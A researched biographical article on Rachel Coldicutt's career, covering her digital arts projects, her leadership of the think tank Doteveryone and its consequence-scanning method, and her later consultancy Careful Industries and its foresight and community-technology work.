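# Rachel Coldicutt's career, from digital media to Doteveryone and Careful Industries

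## Digital work in publishing, broadcasting and the arts, 1995 to 2015

Rachel Coldicutt is a British technology researcher and strategist who works on the social effects of new technologies, first as head of a think tank and then through organisations she founded. Before that, she spent about twenty years on digital projects for publishers, broadcasters and arts bodies, including encyclopaedias, a website for teenagers, an online museum collection and an opera. This work gave her experience of releasing products to the public and watching how people used them, well before she began advising others on how to do it responsibly.

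### Reference books and a teenage website

Coldicutt graduated in English from King's College, Cambridge, in 1995 and went to work on reference books as their publishers were moving them to CD-ROM and then to the web. She was a database assistant at Oxford University Press and worked on Cassell's concise dictionary. In 1997 she joined Encarta, Microsoft's multimedia encyclopaedia, as an editor and proofreader, and in 1999 she became an online history editor at Encyclopaedia Britannica. The Museums and the Web conference's *Speaker Biography* (2005) also lists the New Dictionary of National Biography and dates her work in interactive media from 1995.

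In New Constellations' *Rachel Coldicutt*, an audio interview from later in her career, Coldicutt recalls that many of her jobs had not existed a year earlier, and that some were created because she turned up and was interested. Working online also appealed to her because she could write to people instead of phoning them, and could publish without asking anyone's approval. She has a stutter, which was much stronger when she was young, and offices in the 1990s did a lot of their business by telephone. When she left university, many people told her they couldn't employ her because of her stutter.

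After working briefly on the entertainment and lifestyle pages of BT Openworld, an internet service run by the telephone company BT, she moved to the BBC, where she edited "So...", a site for teenagers. According to the 2005 biography, her title was interactive editor and her audience was aged 12 to 16.

### Every Object Tells a Story

In 2003 the Victoria and Albert Museum (V&A), the national museum of art and design in London, hired Coldicutt to manage a project that combined catalogue entries with an online community. She and Katie Streten, who worked for Channel 4, the project's broadcasting partner, explain the thinking behind it in *Democratize And Distribute* (Coldicutt and Streten, 2005). They argue that museums had behaved like broadcasters, with one authoritative voice addressing a large, silent audience. The internet connects many people to many others, so a museum that wanted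 an audience there would have to host a conversation.

Culture Online, a government agency, commissioned the project, and the V&A's Learning and Interpretation Department led it. The V&A and museums in Tyne and Wear, Brighton and Hove, and Birmingham supplied the objects. Ultralab, a learning-technology centre at Anglia Polytechnic University, was the technology partner. Channel 4 handled marketing, design and publicity, and did some of the editing. It also managed the public's contributions, since it already ran busy forums. Its policy was to interfere very little with these contributions beyond what the law required.

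The team set out to put photographs of 1,600 museum objects online. Biographical summaries sometimes credit all 1,600 to the V&A, but Coldicutt and Streten say they came from four museum collections. Members of the public could add their own objects and stories, which the site displayed in the same way as the museum pieces. Each contribution had up to four labels, linking it to a time, a place, a person and a theme. The labels recorded the author's view of the object, whether or not it was correct. Readers could follow the labels from one object to another, or read everything by a named author. Curators also wrote stories, some of them quite personal. The collection included a lipstick kiss from the model Kate Moss and a *Star Wars* toy, which its owner described with great affection about twenty years after he had stopped playing with it.

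Coldicutt and Streten raise the obvious objection that the public gets things wrong. They give *The Da Vinci Code* as an example of what a little art history can do, and quote a librarian's complaint that Wikipedia, then about four years old, lacked authority. Their answer was to show conflicting accounts side by side and let readers reach their own understanding. This works better for what an object means to somebody than for who made it and when. The site's design partly allowed for this limit, because every museum object kept its standard catalogue details.

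The project had to attract a million visitors and 50,000 public contributions by the end of 2005, so one visitor in twenty had to write something. These figures are targets from a paper published in the month the site launched, though they sometimes look like achievements when people repeat them. The V&A's three London sites had 2.7 million visits in 2003/4. The conference's organisers, Archives & Museum Informatics, grouped the project with several others in which ordinary people were adding material "that only they could offer".

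### The Twitter opera

Coldicutt and Streten had pointed to *Big Brother*, the reality show whose viewers voted contestants out, as evidence that audiences care about a drama they can influence. Later, in 2006, Coldicutt was a multi-platform editor on the show and other programmes. New Digital Age's *My Digital Hero* lists Endemol, the show's producer, among her employers. She was also freelancing for the Royal Opera House in London in 2006, and in 2008 she became its head of digital media.

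In early August 2009 the Royal Opera House posted the start of a story on Twitter. A man and a woman stand arm in arm in Covent Garden early in the morning, and he turns to her and sings. Anyone with an account could add the next line in up to 140 characters. According to Adair (2009), in *To aria is human, to tweet divine*, the model was the party game Consequences, in which each player writes a line, folds the paper and passes it on. Twitter users, however, could read the story so far. Katz (2009), in *UK's Royal Opera House to perform 'Twitter' opera*, reported that by 11 August there were more than 350 contributors and the story included a talking cat and a hero kidnapped by a flock of birds. The blog Timnovate (2009) put the final total at about 900 messages.

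Professionals then adapted this for singing. The fullest account is *Twitterdaemmerung* (2009), by the German broadcaster DW. John Lloyd Davies, the opera house's head of opera development, had been guiding the story anonymously as its "mystery director", and he added narration to hold the plot together. The composers Helen Porter and Marc Teitler had two days to set as much of it as they could, and mixed their own music with tunes from Mozart and Wagner. A mezzo-soprano and a baritone sang all the parts, with cardboard signs round their necks to show which character they were playing, while a pianist played and the audience sat on the floor. The piece ran for about twenty minutes. It opened in a secondary hall on Saturday 5 September, during the Deloitte Ignite arts festival, under the title *Twitterdämmerung*, after Wagner's *Götterdämmerung*.

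When Official London Theatre's *Royal Opera Twitters new show* (2009) announced the Twitter opera, Alison Duthie, who ran the opera house's contemporary programme, called it "the people's opera". But Helen Woods, a contributor, told DW that nothing she wrote had survived except as ideas, and that she suspected only a handful of authors had made it into the final version. Hers is only one account, but 900 messages don't fit into twenty minutes, so someone at the opera house had to discard most of them. The critic Norman Lebrecht thought the project was a publicity gimmick. Lloyd Davies made no great claims for its quality, and called it a kind of pastiche game that might make the word "opera" less forbidding.

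The opera house billed the project as the world's first "online opera story", which is a narrow category, and Lebrecht pointed out to Katz that people had been writing collaborative novels on the internet for years, without much success. Coldicutt's own part in the project is uncertain. Biographies credit her with staging the opera alongside the Royal Opera House, and a Twitter project would naturally fall to a head of digital media. But Katz and DW, who between them name the director, the composers and Duthie, don't mention her. It is safer to describe the opera as a project of the house while she ran its digital media than to credit it to her.

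### Culture Hack Day and Caper

Her role in the next venture is much clearer. At a hack day, programmers spend a day or two building rough prototypes, usually from newly released data. The Royal Opera House ran one for the arts over a weekend in January 2011, in the basement of the advertising agency Wieden+Kennedy. More than 65 people took part, according to W+K London's own account, *Culture Hack Weekender*. Teams worked with data from organisations including the UK Film Council, the Royal Opera House and Culture Grid, a store of museum and library records. Across the road, each hour began with three strictly timed talks, which the audience then argued about for 45 minutes.

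Watershed, a Bristol arts centre, described some of the results. One team built a site that displays Samuel Pepys's reviews of the plays he saw. Another programmer mapped theatres against branches of Tesco. Luke Blaney worked on a common scheme for theatre data, because theatres all described their productions differently.

Coldicutt gave her reasons at a debrief the following month, which Belam (2011) wrote up in *Culture Hack Day*. She thought technologists were in many ways being more creative than some cultural institutions, and she wanted the two to meet. Belam notes that many people never get to work with developers and can come to see building a website as an IT job for outside contractors. Arts bodies also often worked in isolation from one another and might be taking for granted some of the material they held: "loads of things hidden that are really cool". But one reader commented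 under Belam's post that they had left a similar event depressed, because the museums didn't understand why they should release their data and the technologists assumed that releasing it was worth paying for simply because it was the right thing to do.

Coldicutt was still speaking for the Royal Opera House at that debrief, so Culture Hack Day came before Caper, the agency she founded with the producer Katy Beale in 2011, although biographies tend to list it as a Caper project. She took the project with her, and Caper was running Culture Hack by September 2011, according to Alpha-ville's festival biography *Katy Beale*. The agency also devised digital strategies and managed projects for arts organisations, including the Southbank Centre and the Royal Shakespeare Company.

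Coldicutt was still arguing for open data at the end of 2013, when she and the producer Kim Plowright gave a talk at the Open Data Institute (ODI) shortly before Culture Hack launched a public data repository. According to the summary in the ODI's *What's the point of cultural open data?* (2013), data from the arts won't help anyone choose a school or a hospital, but it might open up new ways of understanding history and experiencing art.

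### Happenstance

Happenstance, Caper's best-documented project, kept programmers on site for ten weeks, rather than the weekend of a typical hack day. Coldicutt conceived it with Laura Sillars, co-director of the Site Gallery in Sheffield. Chris Bilton of the University of Warwick led the team that studied it. A pilot fund for digital research in the arts, set up by the innovation charity Nesta, Arts Council England and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, paid for the project. According to *Happenstance Report* (Bilton, 2012), the fund received 494 applications and backed eight projects.

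The scheme aimed to place two technologists in each of three arts organisations without telling them what to make. The other hosts were Lighthouse, a digital culture agency in Brighton, and Spike Island, a large complex of studios and galleries in Bristol. Caper recruited the six residents, paired them up, found each pair a local mentor and helped resolve problems. Design Week's *Technologists compete for £8000 bursaries* gives the pay as £8,000 each, plus £1,000 for expenses and materials. It wrongly gives the length as twelve months. The residents worked two or three days a week from 19 March to 25 May 2012, in two five-week "sprints".

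The word comes from agile software development, in which teams build something small and cheap, see whether it works and then decide what to do next. Caper had planned to run the residencies using formal agile methods, but the arts organisations were uneasy about the approach and the residents doubted that all of it would transfer, so only the general attitude remained.

At the Site Gallery, Leila Johnston and James Jefferies connected two till-receipt printers to email, Twitter and a telephone line and named them Cathy and Heathcliff. Staff were polite but puzzled at first. They warmed to the printers after the gallery used them in a schools project, where children tweeted at them and watched their own work print out. The residents found no use for a second machine, a robotic drawing arm, and shelved it. At Lighthouse, James Bridle and Natalia Buckley built Offbot, a program that asked staff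 what they were working on and shared the answers around the office. Bridle also wrote code in a public part of the building, with a projector showing each line as he typed it. Buckley noticed that her colleagues emailed people sitting across the room, and the office gave up email for a week.

The work was harder at Spike Island, which had joined the project about three months after the others. Around 500 people passed through the building each day, and Kevin Walker and Linda Sandvik, who began in a public area, struggled to engage with anyone in particular. The work went better in the second sprint, once they moved into the main office. Walker coached staff one at a time, and Sandvik invited local designers in to rethink what a gallery visit could be.

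Bilton's main finding is that the gadgets mattered less than the change in the people around them. Staff grew more confident about technology, including about when to do without it, and Lighthouse's director rated the residencies above a year of conferences and seminars. Bilton acknowledges that the study lasted only about six months, that the three hosts were not typical, and that the evidence for lasting change is largely what participants said and expected. The researchers were not quite outsiders either, since one director felt that their central role had "skewed" the project's management. An induction week shrank to a day, the planned debrief week never happened, and some residents spent time fixing routine IT problems. The best sign of a lasting effect, though a small one, is that the Site Gallery later reused the printer technology in its own project with Folksy, an online craft marketplace.

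### How far the projects connect to her later work

Every Object Tells a Story, the Twitter opera and Happenstance all let outsiders take part in work that an institution normally keeps for its own experts, but they gave those outsiders different amounts of power. The V&A's contributors published under their own names and chose their own labels. The opera's contributors supplied raw material to professionals, who cut it as they liked. Happenstance reversed the roles, with technologists as the outsiders and arts staff as the learners. It is the closest of the three to Coldicutt's next work, at the think tank Doteveryone, where public understanding of technology was a central concern.

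She doesn't explicitly draw that line in the New Constellations interview, where she talks at length about her career and ideas but mentions none of the three. The ideas do carry over, though. She says the internet makes "many publics" possible and that institutions have not caught up, which is close to the argument she and Streten made in 2005. She also complains that people now get a car's dashboard and never see under the bonnet, a problem Bridle's projected code was meant to address. But her optimism has gone. The 2005 paper has "democratize" in its title, while in the interview she says that "nothing is inherently democratising". When New Digital Age asked for her biggest achievement in digital, she chose her work at Doteveryone over anything from the arts. She most wanted somebody to solve the problem of online community, because the web was meant to bring people together but was making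 them more individualistic.

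## Leading Doteveryone, 2015 to 2019

Coldicutt joined Doteveryone around the end of 2015, soon after it started, and ran it from November 2016 to November 2019. It was a small charity with a broad purpose. Its staff wrote reports, built prototypes and designed exercises for companies, and they also did much of the work that biographies credit to her.

### From a lecture to a think tank

On 30 March 2015 Martha Lane Fox, a co-founder of the travel website Lastminute.com and a member of the House of Lords, gave the BBC's Richard Dimbleby Lecture at the Science Museum in London. She called for a new national institution to make Britain "the most digital nation on the planet" (Lane Fox, 2015, *Dot Everyone*, an extract from the lecture). She thought the internet's values came from a dialogue between private companies and public bodies, and that the public side needed strengthening. More than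 10,000 people signed her petition for the idea, according to *3 years on and lots has happened* (Lane Fox, 2018).

Lane Fox already chaired Go ON UK, a partnership of ten large private and public organisations that helped people get online. Go ON UK merged with Doteveryone in April 2016, according to Age UK London's *Past Projects* (2015, later updated). Doteveryone absorbed Go ON UK in practice, but the older charity survived legally. A separate Doteveryone company, formed in December 2015, never traded and closed in May 2017 (Companies House, *Company Overview for DOTEVERYONE (09899322)*). Go ON UK's company, which dated from 2009, then took the Doteveryone name in October 2017 (Companies House, *Company Overview for DOTEVERYONE (06960661)*).

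Some of the early projects continued Go ON UK's work. The team looked for the best ways to teach basic digital skills in two London boroughs, and placed digital mentors in MPs' offices for two months. But in February 2017, three months after Coldicutt took charge, Doteveryone announced that it was handing its basic skills work to the Tech Partnership. From then on, Doteveryone focused on responsible technology, which it defined as technology that serves the interests of both the individual and the public, protects against harm and offers people a fair and transparent exchange.

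Doteveryone's closing report, *Five years fighting for better tech for everyone*, by Hannah Kitcher and Catherine Miller (2020), lists 29 funders but not how much each gave. They include the Wellcome Trust, the National Lottery Community Fund, Omidyar Network, BT, Google's charitable arm and the government department responsible for digital policy. Some of the money therefore came from organisations whose behaviour Doteveryone wanted to change. Doteveryone stated publicly that funders had no influence over its priorities or policies.

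### Was she the founding chief executive?

Doteveryone's own posts show that Russell Davies was its CEO before Coldicutt. Many biographies nevertheless call her the "founding CEO", as did the chair of a UK Parliament committee when she later gave evidence there. In October 2016, Lane Fox (2016) announced in *A new CEO for Doteveryone* that Coldicutt, then director of products and services, would succeed Davies on 1 November. Lane Fox called Davies the "interim CEO", which may explain the confusion, but Coldicutt called him "our first CEO" when she announced her departure in July 2019 (Doteveryone, 2019).

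The same post describes her four years there as "setting up Doteveryone", so the word "founding" has some basis. She was there early and led the organisation for most of its life. But Lane Fox founded it, and Coldicutt was its second chief executive.

### Skills and understanding

In 2018 the team published *People, Power and Technology*, a pair of reports on what the British public thought and knew about the internet. The team distinguished digital skills, the ability to use the internet, from digital understanding, a grasp of what using it implies and how to question and shape it. A skills course would count someone who can order a taxi on a phone as a success, even if they have no idea how the company sets the fare or what it does with the journey data.

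Lane Fox had already moved a House of Lords debate on digital understanding in September 2017, and the team later piloted Be a Better Internetter, a public health campaign for people's online lives. But the research also suggested that understanding alone would not be enough. In the 2018 survey, 92% of the public wanted a single place to find out their rights online, and only 28% felt they knew where to go for help.

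A follow-up survey in 2020 found that 81% of respondents thought the internet had made life better for people like them, while 58% thought it had been good for society. SCL's *Doteveryone report recommends creation of an Office for Responsible Technology* (2020) also reports that nearly half felt they had no choice but to sign up to services despite their concerns. Clearer terms don't help much if people can't realistically refuse them.

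### The Office for Responsible Technology

In response, the team proposed changing how the government regulated technology. In May 2018 it made the case for an independent internet regulator. It then spent more than 35 hours interviewing regulators, lawyers, technologists, campaigners and others, and changed its mind as a result. Doteveryone's *Introducing the Office for Responsible Technology* explains that every regulator was by then dealing with digital technology in its own sector, so a single body in command of the whole internet couldn't work.

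The revised proposal, published that October, was for an Office for Responsible Technology with three functions:

- **Helping other regulators.** The Office would check whether they had the powers, money and expertise they needed, and warn them about emerging technologies. One of its first jobs might be to review the gaps in the rules on online political campaigning.
- **Providing evidence.** It would research the benefits and harms of technology, give the public clear guidance and consult people on the values behind regulation, such as how to weigh free speech against freedom from abuse.
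- **Supporting redress.** It would set standards for how companies handle complaints and mediate when a company's own process failed. This would include collective cases, for example where an algorithm had discriminated against a whole group.

Doteveryone estimated the cost at about £37 million a year, based on comparable bodies. It said the benefits would repay this a hundred times over, which would mean about £3.7 billion a year, but gave no calculation.

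Some objections to a new body remained after the idea of a single regulator was dropped. *Regulating for Responsible Technology*, a summary by the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, describes the Office as sitting above the existing regulators, which raises the question of what happens when they disagree with it. The Office could identify a gap in a regulator's statutory powers, but only Parliament could fill it. The Office's role also overlapped with that of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government was then setting up. Doteveryone wanted ministers to expand the Centre until it could do the Office's job.

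The government did not create the Office. It pursued a separate plan for online harms, which led to the Online Safety Act 2023, enforced by the communications regulator Ofcom. Regulators now coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which has a team that scans for emerging technologies, much like part of the Office's first function (DRCF, 2026). There is also a Regulatory Innovation Office, whose chair wants regulation that brings new technologies to market and balances safety with economic opportunity, according to King's College London's *Lord Willetts sets out vision for pro-innovation regulation to boost UK growth* (2026). The Office's third function is the most clearly missing, because none of these bodies mediates individual disputes between the public and technology companies.

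### From a trustmark to consequence scanning

Doteveryone also tried to change companies directly. In early 2017 many people were suggesting a label for ethical technology, like the Fairtrade mark on food. In *Why we haven't made a trustmark for technology*, Laura James, a Doteveryone associate, explains that digital products, unlike bananas, change with every software update, and that they vary so much that a checklist for fitness trackers would be of no use for most other products.

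The team's first solution was to base the mark on values and back it with a public store of evidence that companies could keep up to date. It tested this for two months with a small group of organisations, which found the evidence hard to produce, partly because it touched on commercial secrets and partly because small companies had no time. The organisations benefited most from being made to think about how they could work better, which surprised the team because they were already trying to behave ethically. A full scheme would also have needed years of investment and a large body to enforce it, and few consumers were yet choosing products on ethical grounds. So the team dropped the label and turned its questions into TechTransformed, a set of free resources for product teams.

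The best-known of these is consequence scanning, a workshop in which a team considers the intended and unintended effects of what it is building. Safety Tech Network's *Consequence Scanning* credits Sam Brown, who managed the TechTransformed programme, with creating the method. Coldicutt's documented role is smaller; she and Brown wrote an article about it in June 2019. Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning* sets out three questions for the team. What are the intended and unintended consequences of this product or feature? Which positive ones do we want to focus on? Which ones do we want to mitigate?

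The British government team that makes GOV.UK Forms, a tool for building online forms, ran a one-hour consequence scanning session before opening the tool to more users. The session, which the team's designers describe in *Consequence scanning* (2023), closely followed the steps in Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning Recommended Structure*.

The facilitators began the session by explaining the question of what might happen once GOV.UK Forms was open to all. People then worked alone, posting notes on a shared online whiteboard about what could go well or badly. They had prompts such as who might not benefit, who would be accountable when something went wrong, and what unforeseen uses people might find. Next they read each other's notes and added any ideas these gave them. Working alone first gives quieter people a chance to contribute before anyone else's opinion takes over. The group then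 sorted similar notes into themes.

The team then sorted the consequences into those it could act on, those it could only influence and those beyond its control, which it could monitor. It divided the first two groups into positive outcomes to focus on and outcomes to mitigate, though some belonged in both. The team couldn't simply reuse its answers to the first question for this step, because an intended consequence can be bad and an unintended one good. The participants voted on which risks to tackle first. Afterwards the team decided what to solve now, next or later, and created tasks for the work.

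The designers came away with a clearer view of their risks, but they don't list the risks they found, so it is hard to judge whether they would have missed any without the session. Doteveryone recommended running a session when a team first conceives a product, and again later. The designers disagreed about starting that early because they found the method "not that useful with new and undefined ideas". mySociety's *What is consequence scanning?* also warns that sessions held too early produce very general answers.

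mySociety, a civic technology charity, used the method when it extended its street-fault reporting service to noise and antisocial behaviour, where users would be reporting people and not potholes. It learned of the method from Connected Places Catapult, an innovation body that had adapted it. The software company Salesforce also adopted it and teaches it in *Incorporate Ethics by Design Concepts*, an online course. Adoption is good evidence that teams find a method usable. Whether it leads to less harmful products is a different matter, and no published study appears to have tested that.

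### The tech workers' survey

Doteveryone also wanted to know how often people in the industry saw something they thought was harmful, and what they did about it. *People, Power and Technology: The Tech Workers' View* (Miller and Coldicutt, 2019) presented the results that May. Catherine Miller wrote the report and Coldicutt edited it. Miller led the research with Sam Brown, Alao Abiola and Jacob Ohrvik-Stott.

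The polling company Ipsos MORI surveyed 1,010 people in the UK between 25 February and 6 March 2019. They belonged to an online panel and worked in roles that the government classes as digital, data and technology professions. According to Ipsos' *Technology Professionals Survey*, the mix of roles and other characteristics "fell out naturally", meaning nobody set quotas to make the sample match the workforce.

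Of these workers, 28% had seen a decision about a technology that they felt could have negative consequences for people or society. Their examples included addictive features, poor testing and job losses from automation. Of those who had seen such a decision, 18% said they had left a company as a result. They made up about 5% of everyone in the survey, or 53 people.

| | All tech workers | AI workers |
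|---|---|---|
| Had seen a potentially harmful decision | 28% | 59% |
| Left a company, as a share of those who had seen one | 18% | 27% |
| Left a company, as a share of the whole group | 5% | 16% |

The AI figures are striking but need more caution. Miller and Coldicutt don't report how many AI workers they surveyed. Only 53 people in the whole survey had left a job for this reason, so the 16% must represent a few dozen people at most. The answers also depend on what each person considered harmful and why they remember leaving. The survey is decent evidence that such resignations happened and were probably more common in AI, but it can't establish a precise rate.

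Leaving was also less common than raising concerns. About half of those who had seen a worrying decision raised it with colleagues, and nearly as many went to a manager or human resources. Of those who reported their concerns, 79% said the outcome was satisfactory. This result is more reassuring than the resignations, which people tend to quote.

The survey supported both Doteveryone's policy work and its tools. Workers chose government regulation as the most effective way to make companies consider consequences, and only 2% chose a voluntary oath. AI workers instead preferred company policies. Of all the workers, 78% wanted practical resources for thinking about the effects of their work. However, respondents could say this without committing to use such resources, and they ranked anticipating consequences as the lowest priority in their jobs.

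### "Better than ethics"

Coldicutt gave her final talk as chief executive in Bradford on 27 November 2019, her "last-but-one day". She had planned to stay until the end of the year, before looking for new roles and working on a book. In *Better than ethics* (Coldicutt, 2019), she argued that the technology industry's many codes of ethics might be setting a minimum, "what can be got away with, not what should be done".

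Doteveryone had been collecting these codes for a couple of years, and its list ran to 27 pages. She said none of them had really caught on. She suspected that companies in particular used them to agree on the lowest standard they could credibly adopt. She thought the United Nations' work on human rights and its Sustainable Development Goals already showed broad agreement outside the industry about what is good for people, and that technology needed a similar vision, not another list of rules. Hers was "just enough internet": products that collect only the data they need, as much automation as is useful, and less time spent on phones.

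She offered the point about companies as a suspicion and didn't examine any particular code to prove it. A minimum can also be worth having, as with building regulations and food hygiene rules, which work because somebody enforces them. Lack of enforcement may be a bigger problem with ethical codes than lack of ambition, and the Office for Responsible Technology was meant to solve the enforcement problem. Her general goals have a weakness too, since two companies can endorse human rights and still disagree about whether to sell facial recognition to the police.

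In the talk, she also criticised her own organisation, saying that some of Doteveryone's effort to measure digital understanding "might have slightly missed the point", because nobody can understand the whole digital world. European data protection law might entitle people to an explanation of an automated decision, but it doesn't give them the time to read it. Expecting individuals to understand more could even reduce their power, by making them responsible for problems that companies had created. This criticism goes further than the 2018 reports, which had treated low understanding as something to improve.

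### The OBE and the closure

A month after Coldicutt left, the government made her an Officer of the Order of the British Empire (OBE). The London Gazette's *New Year Honours List* (2019), published on 28 December, gives the reason as "For services to the Digital Society" and still lists her as chief executive of Doteveryone.

Doteveryone had hoped to choose Coldicutt's successor by the end of September, but Catherine Miller was interim chief executive when it announced on 28 May 2020 that it was closing. It attributed the closure to its success, saying that the debate about technology's effects on society had become mainstream and that many other organisations were now working on the subject. Lane Fox said that stopping could be as important as starting up.

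Money was also a factor. On her blog, in *Weeknotes* (2020), James quotes Lane Fox as saying that "a small, independent charity hustling for funding" could never have continued the work in the way that larger organisations could. The staff did not think the job was finished. Earlier that month they had again called for an Office for Responsible Technology and published the follow-up survey, in which fewer than a fifth of the public believed that technology companies designed products with their best interests in mind.

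The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, took over Doteveryone's research and agreed to continue *People, Power and Technology*. It also still maintains Doteveryone's website. The Open Data Institute took over TechTransformed and planned to offer training in consequence scanning alongside its own toolkits (Open Data Institute, 2020). The company behind the Doteveryone charity was dissolved in November 2021.

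Consequence scanning has since become an online tool, which the Open Data Institute's *Consequence and Risk Evaluation (CARE)* page describes. The tool takes users through the exercise and produces a downloadable register of risks. Anyone can run one assessment for free, while members can run unlimited assessments and have an AI system suggest consequences or draft the full assessment. An AI draft would save a team time, but it would also let them skip the conversation that Brown's workshop was designed to make them have.

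## Careful Industries and Promising Trouble

When Coldicutt announced in July 2019 that she would leave Doteveryone, she was considering hands-on work with a new regulator, advisory roles or "perhaps something more political". In Doteveryone's announcement, she also said she was working on a book about how automation and responsibility for the climate would make or break gender equality. She asked who should care for people and the planet if that became the only good work left, and what that work would be worth.

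The book doesn't seem to have appeared. The biography accompanying the January 2025 podcast interview *Careful technology with Rachel Coldicutt* (Byford and Coldicutt, 2025) lists her employers, board work and OBE but no book. But Careful Industries, the research consultancy she founded, calls care the "organising principle" of all its work.

### One team, two organisations

Careful Industries is a company registered in England and Wales. Coldicutt was its only member of staff at the start of 2021. By the end of that year it had six people, working remotely from around the UK and abroad. In Careful Trouble's annual review, *2022* (2022), she describes 2022 as the first fully operational year.

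Careful Industries and Promising Trouble, its not-for-profit sister organisation that began in 2021, were jointly called Careful Trouble. Careful Industries, a consultancy, did foresight and strategy projects for clients, while Promising Trouble worked on community technology and internet access. Staff could belong to both. For example, Watershed's *Rachael Burton* lists a research manager's employer only as Careful Trouble.

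The consultancy's clients come from government, business, charities and foundations, according to Careful Industries' *Futures*. The firm designs research and workshops for each client and typically delivers a report with policy or strategy recommendations. Careful Industries' *Reports* lists a study for the Royal Academy of Engineering on how engineers could help with very complex social problems. Another study, from summer 2024, combined a map of the government's digital identity projects with a national opinion poll. The firm also sells training, one-to-one mentoring and a tea towel with Coldicutt's phrase "just enough internet".

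### Careful innovation

Coldicutt calls her approach careful innovation. Speaking to the podcast's host, Ben Byford, the day after the British government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, she objected to the plan's language about elite talent and the cutting edge. She said that every leap ahead needs a concerted effort to bring everybody else along, but that usually the leaps continue and very few people benefit.

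For Coldicutt, careful innovation means including people as much as it means knowing the consequences of what you make, reducing the harmful ones where you can, and writing down the rest in a kind of "ethical ledger". She admitted that this sounded "a bit woolly".

The second half clearly builds on Doteveryone's consequence scanning. But Careful Industries also asks clients to state their values, because the trade-offs an organisation will accept depend on its politics and the services it provides. A bank and a housing charity might foresee the same effects from automating their phone lines and still disagree about which are tolerable.

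The weakness is that clients set their own standard, and Coldicutt doesn't say who else would read the ledger. She made a similar complaint about companies' codes of ethics in 2019. But she doesn't claim to be neutral. She told Byford that she is on the left and uses the word "progressive" almost on purpose, because someone could sincerely reason from ethics to "extractive capitalism". She sees a similar problem with "responsible", Doteveryone's word, because it doesn't specify whom a company is responsible to.

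### Relational foresight

Foresight is a set of research methods that use what we know about the present to work out, and influence, what might happen next. Governments and companies often buy it from management consultants. Careful Industries' *The Civil Society Foresight Observatory Discovery Report* (2021) argues that this reinforces the power of people who already have it. Charities and community groups think ahead too, but they rarely have the time or money to turn their ideas into evidence that funders and ministers will use.

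With seed funding from the National Lottery Community Fund, Careful Industries developed an alternative, relational form of foresight. It uses personal and practical experience alongside technical expertise, and explores several possible futures instead of making one confident forecast. It involves considering whether a future would be just, not only whether technology could bring it about. It also involves exploring awkward problems. Its aim is "transformational change, not just measurable impact", which makes it hard to tell when the method has worked.

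The firm tried it out in autumn 2021 with the designer Stephanie Pau. *Belonging, Care, and Repair* (Barron, Coldicutt and colleagues, 2022) names the thirteen participants. Seven came from charities and community organisations, including Migrants Organise and the Black Environment Network. Three worked for central or local government bodies, two for universities and one for the think tank Onward. One series of workshops dealt with power and justice, and another with life in the climate crisis.

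Participants began by naming their "preoccupations", the worries and values that people tend not to mention in a corporate planning session. These included poverty, borders, religion and deep rest. Participants then imagined these preoccupations in 2036, in an alternative universe that was neither utopia nor dystopia. Each group invented an "intervention", a thing or event in that world, and worked backwards to 2021 to establish what would have to happen first. The groups also designed some of the objects and institutions the world would need, and looked for unintended consequences.

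In the first of the three resulting worlds, every citizen has to join a volunteer corps that repairs climate damage and welcomes refugees. A benevolent AI directs government policy, some years after an earlier AI wrecked public infrastructure. In the second, adults study emotional and spiritual subjects and may spend two months alone in a cave. In the third, after riots in major cities, neighbours of different generations learn Nonviolent Communication, a technique for stating one's needs without judging other people.

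The participants found fault with these ideas, warning that the volunteer corps might become "a citizen-surveillance army" and that schools might drop maths to make space for hope. Barron and colleagues identified three needs from the three worlds: ways for people to belong across social divisions, lifelong learning that helps a society repair itself, and systems of care based on empathy.

Thirteen people can't establish what the whole of civil society needs, and Barron and colleagues acknowledge that the ideas represent only the participants. Their review of conventional foresight is better supported. They read recent reports by McKinsey, Bain, Accenture, the World Economic Forum and others, and found that capitalism was an unexamined assumption in all of them. The reports also presented "resilience" largely as a way to preserve existing institutions. The workshop participants found this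 material hard to understand, which supports Careful Industries' complaint about who foresight is for.

Barron and colleagues did not settle how people would use the three worlds. In *How to use the Civil Society Foresight report* (2022), Careful Industries said it was working with a small group of funders on a shared, growing collection of such futures. The firm now also offers relational foresight as a bespoke service to decision-makers in government and business, who already had plenty of conventional foresight.

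### Community technology and cheaper broadband

Promising Trouble worked with organisations that make or run their own technology because they can't buy what they need or dislike the values behind what is on sale. Coldicutt's examples include care and energy co-operatives, skate parks and arts centres. In *Meet the makers and maintainers in community tech*, Arkley defines community tech as hardware or software that benefits a community group and that the group has the authority to influence or control. A village hall's Facebook page wouldn't count, because the hall benefits from Facebook but has no control over it.

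Arkley works for Power to Change, which supports community businesses in England. In October 2022 it launched the Community Tech: Makers and Maintainers fund with Promising Trouble as its partner. Each grant was £40,000 over two years, according to BSSEC's *Power to Change* (2022), and ten organisations received one. The money was for strengthening technology that a community business already used, not for inventing something new. This fits a thought experiment Coldicutt described to Byford, in which no new technology arrives from tomorrow and everyone has to repair and adapt what they have.

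Grantees had to spend a fifth of the money, or £8,000 each, on "working in the open", publishing their progress and mistakes so that others could learn from them. Power to Change applied the same rule to itself. Its *Community tech programmes* describes how it invited every applicant, successful or not, to a debrief, and interviewed the people who assessed the applications, including Anna Dent of Promising Trouble. Trinity Community Arts, a grantee in Bristol, said in *Tech Maker and Maintainer Grant* (2023) that the money would let it rethink how communities could take back ownership of their data.

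The consultancy inFocus was the programme's outside evaluator. *Empowering Change* (Pimenta, 2024) reports highlights from inFocus's conversations with grantees a little over a year into their funding. These are the grantees' own early accounts, so they can't show whether the technology lasted.

Promising Trouble's other large project was about home internet access in the London boroughs of Lambeth and Southwark. In 2022, Promising Trouble had worked with the health funder Impact on Urban Health on what stops people getting online and how this affects their health. People without a reliable connection struggle to use online medical appointments, claim benefits or look for work. Impact on Urban Health's *Exploring affordable broadband* says the funder then provided £380,520 for February 2023 to February 2025.

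The partners planned for people who had experienced digital exclusion to design a service with engineers, researchers and local organisations. A "Digital Access Innovation Lab" would bring in internet providers and technology companies to test a free or very cheap home connection, and the partners hoped to have a pilot site in 2024. They also planned to consider skills, awareness and motivation, since a cheap connection is little use to someone who can't fill in an online form. Impact on Urban Health's account describes only these plans and doesn't report how many homes were connected, if any, or any effect on people's health.

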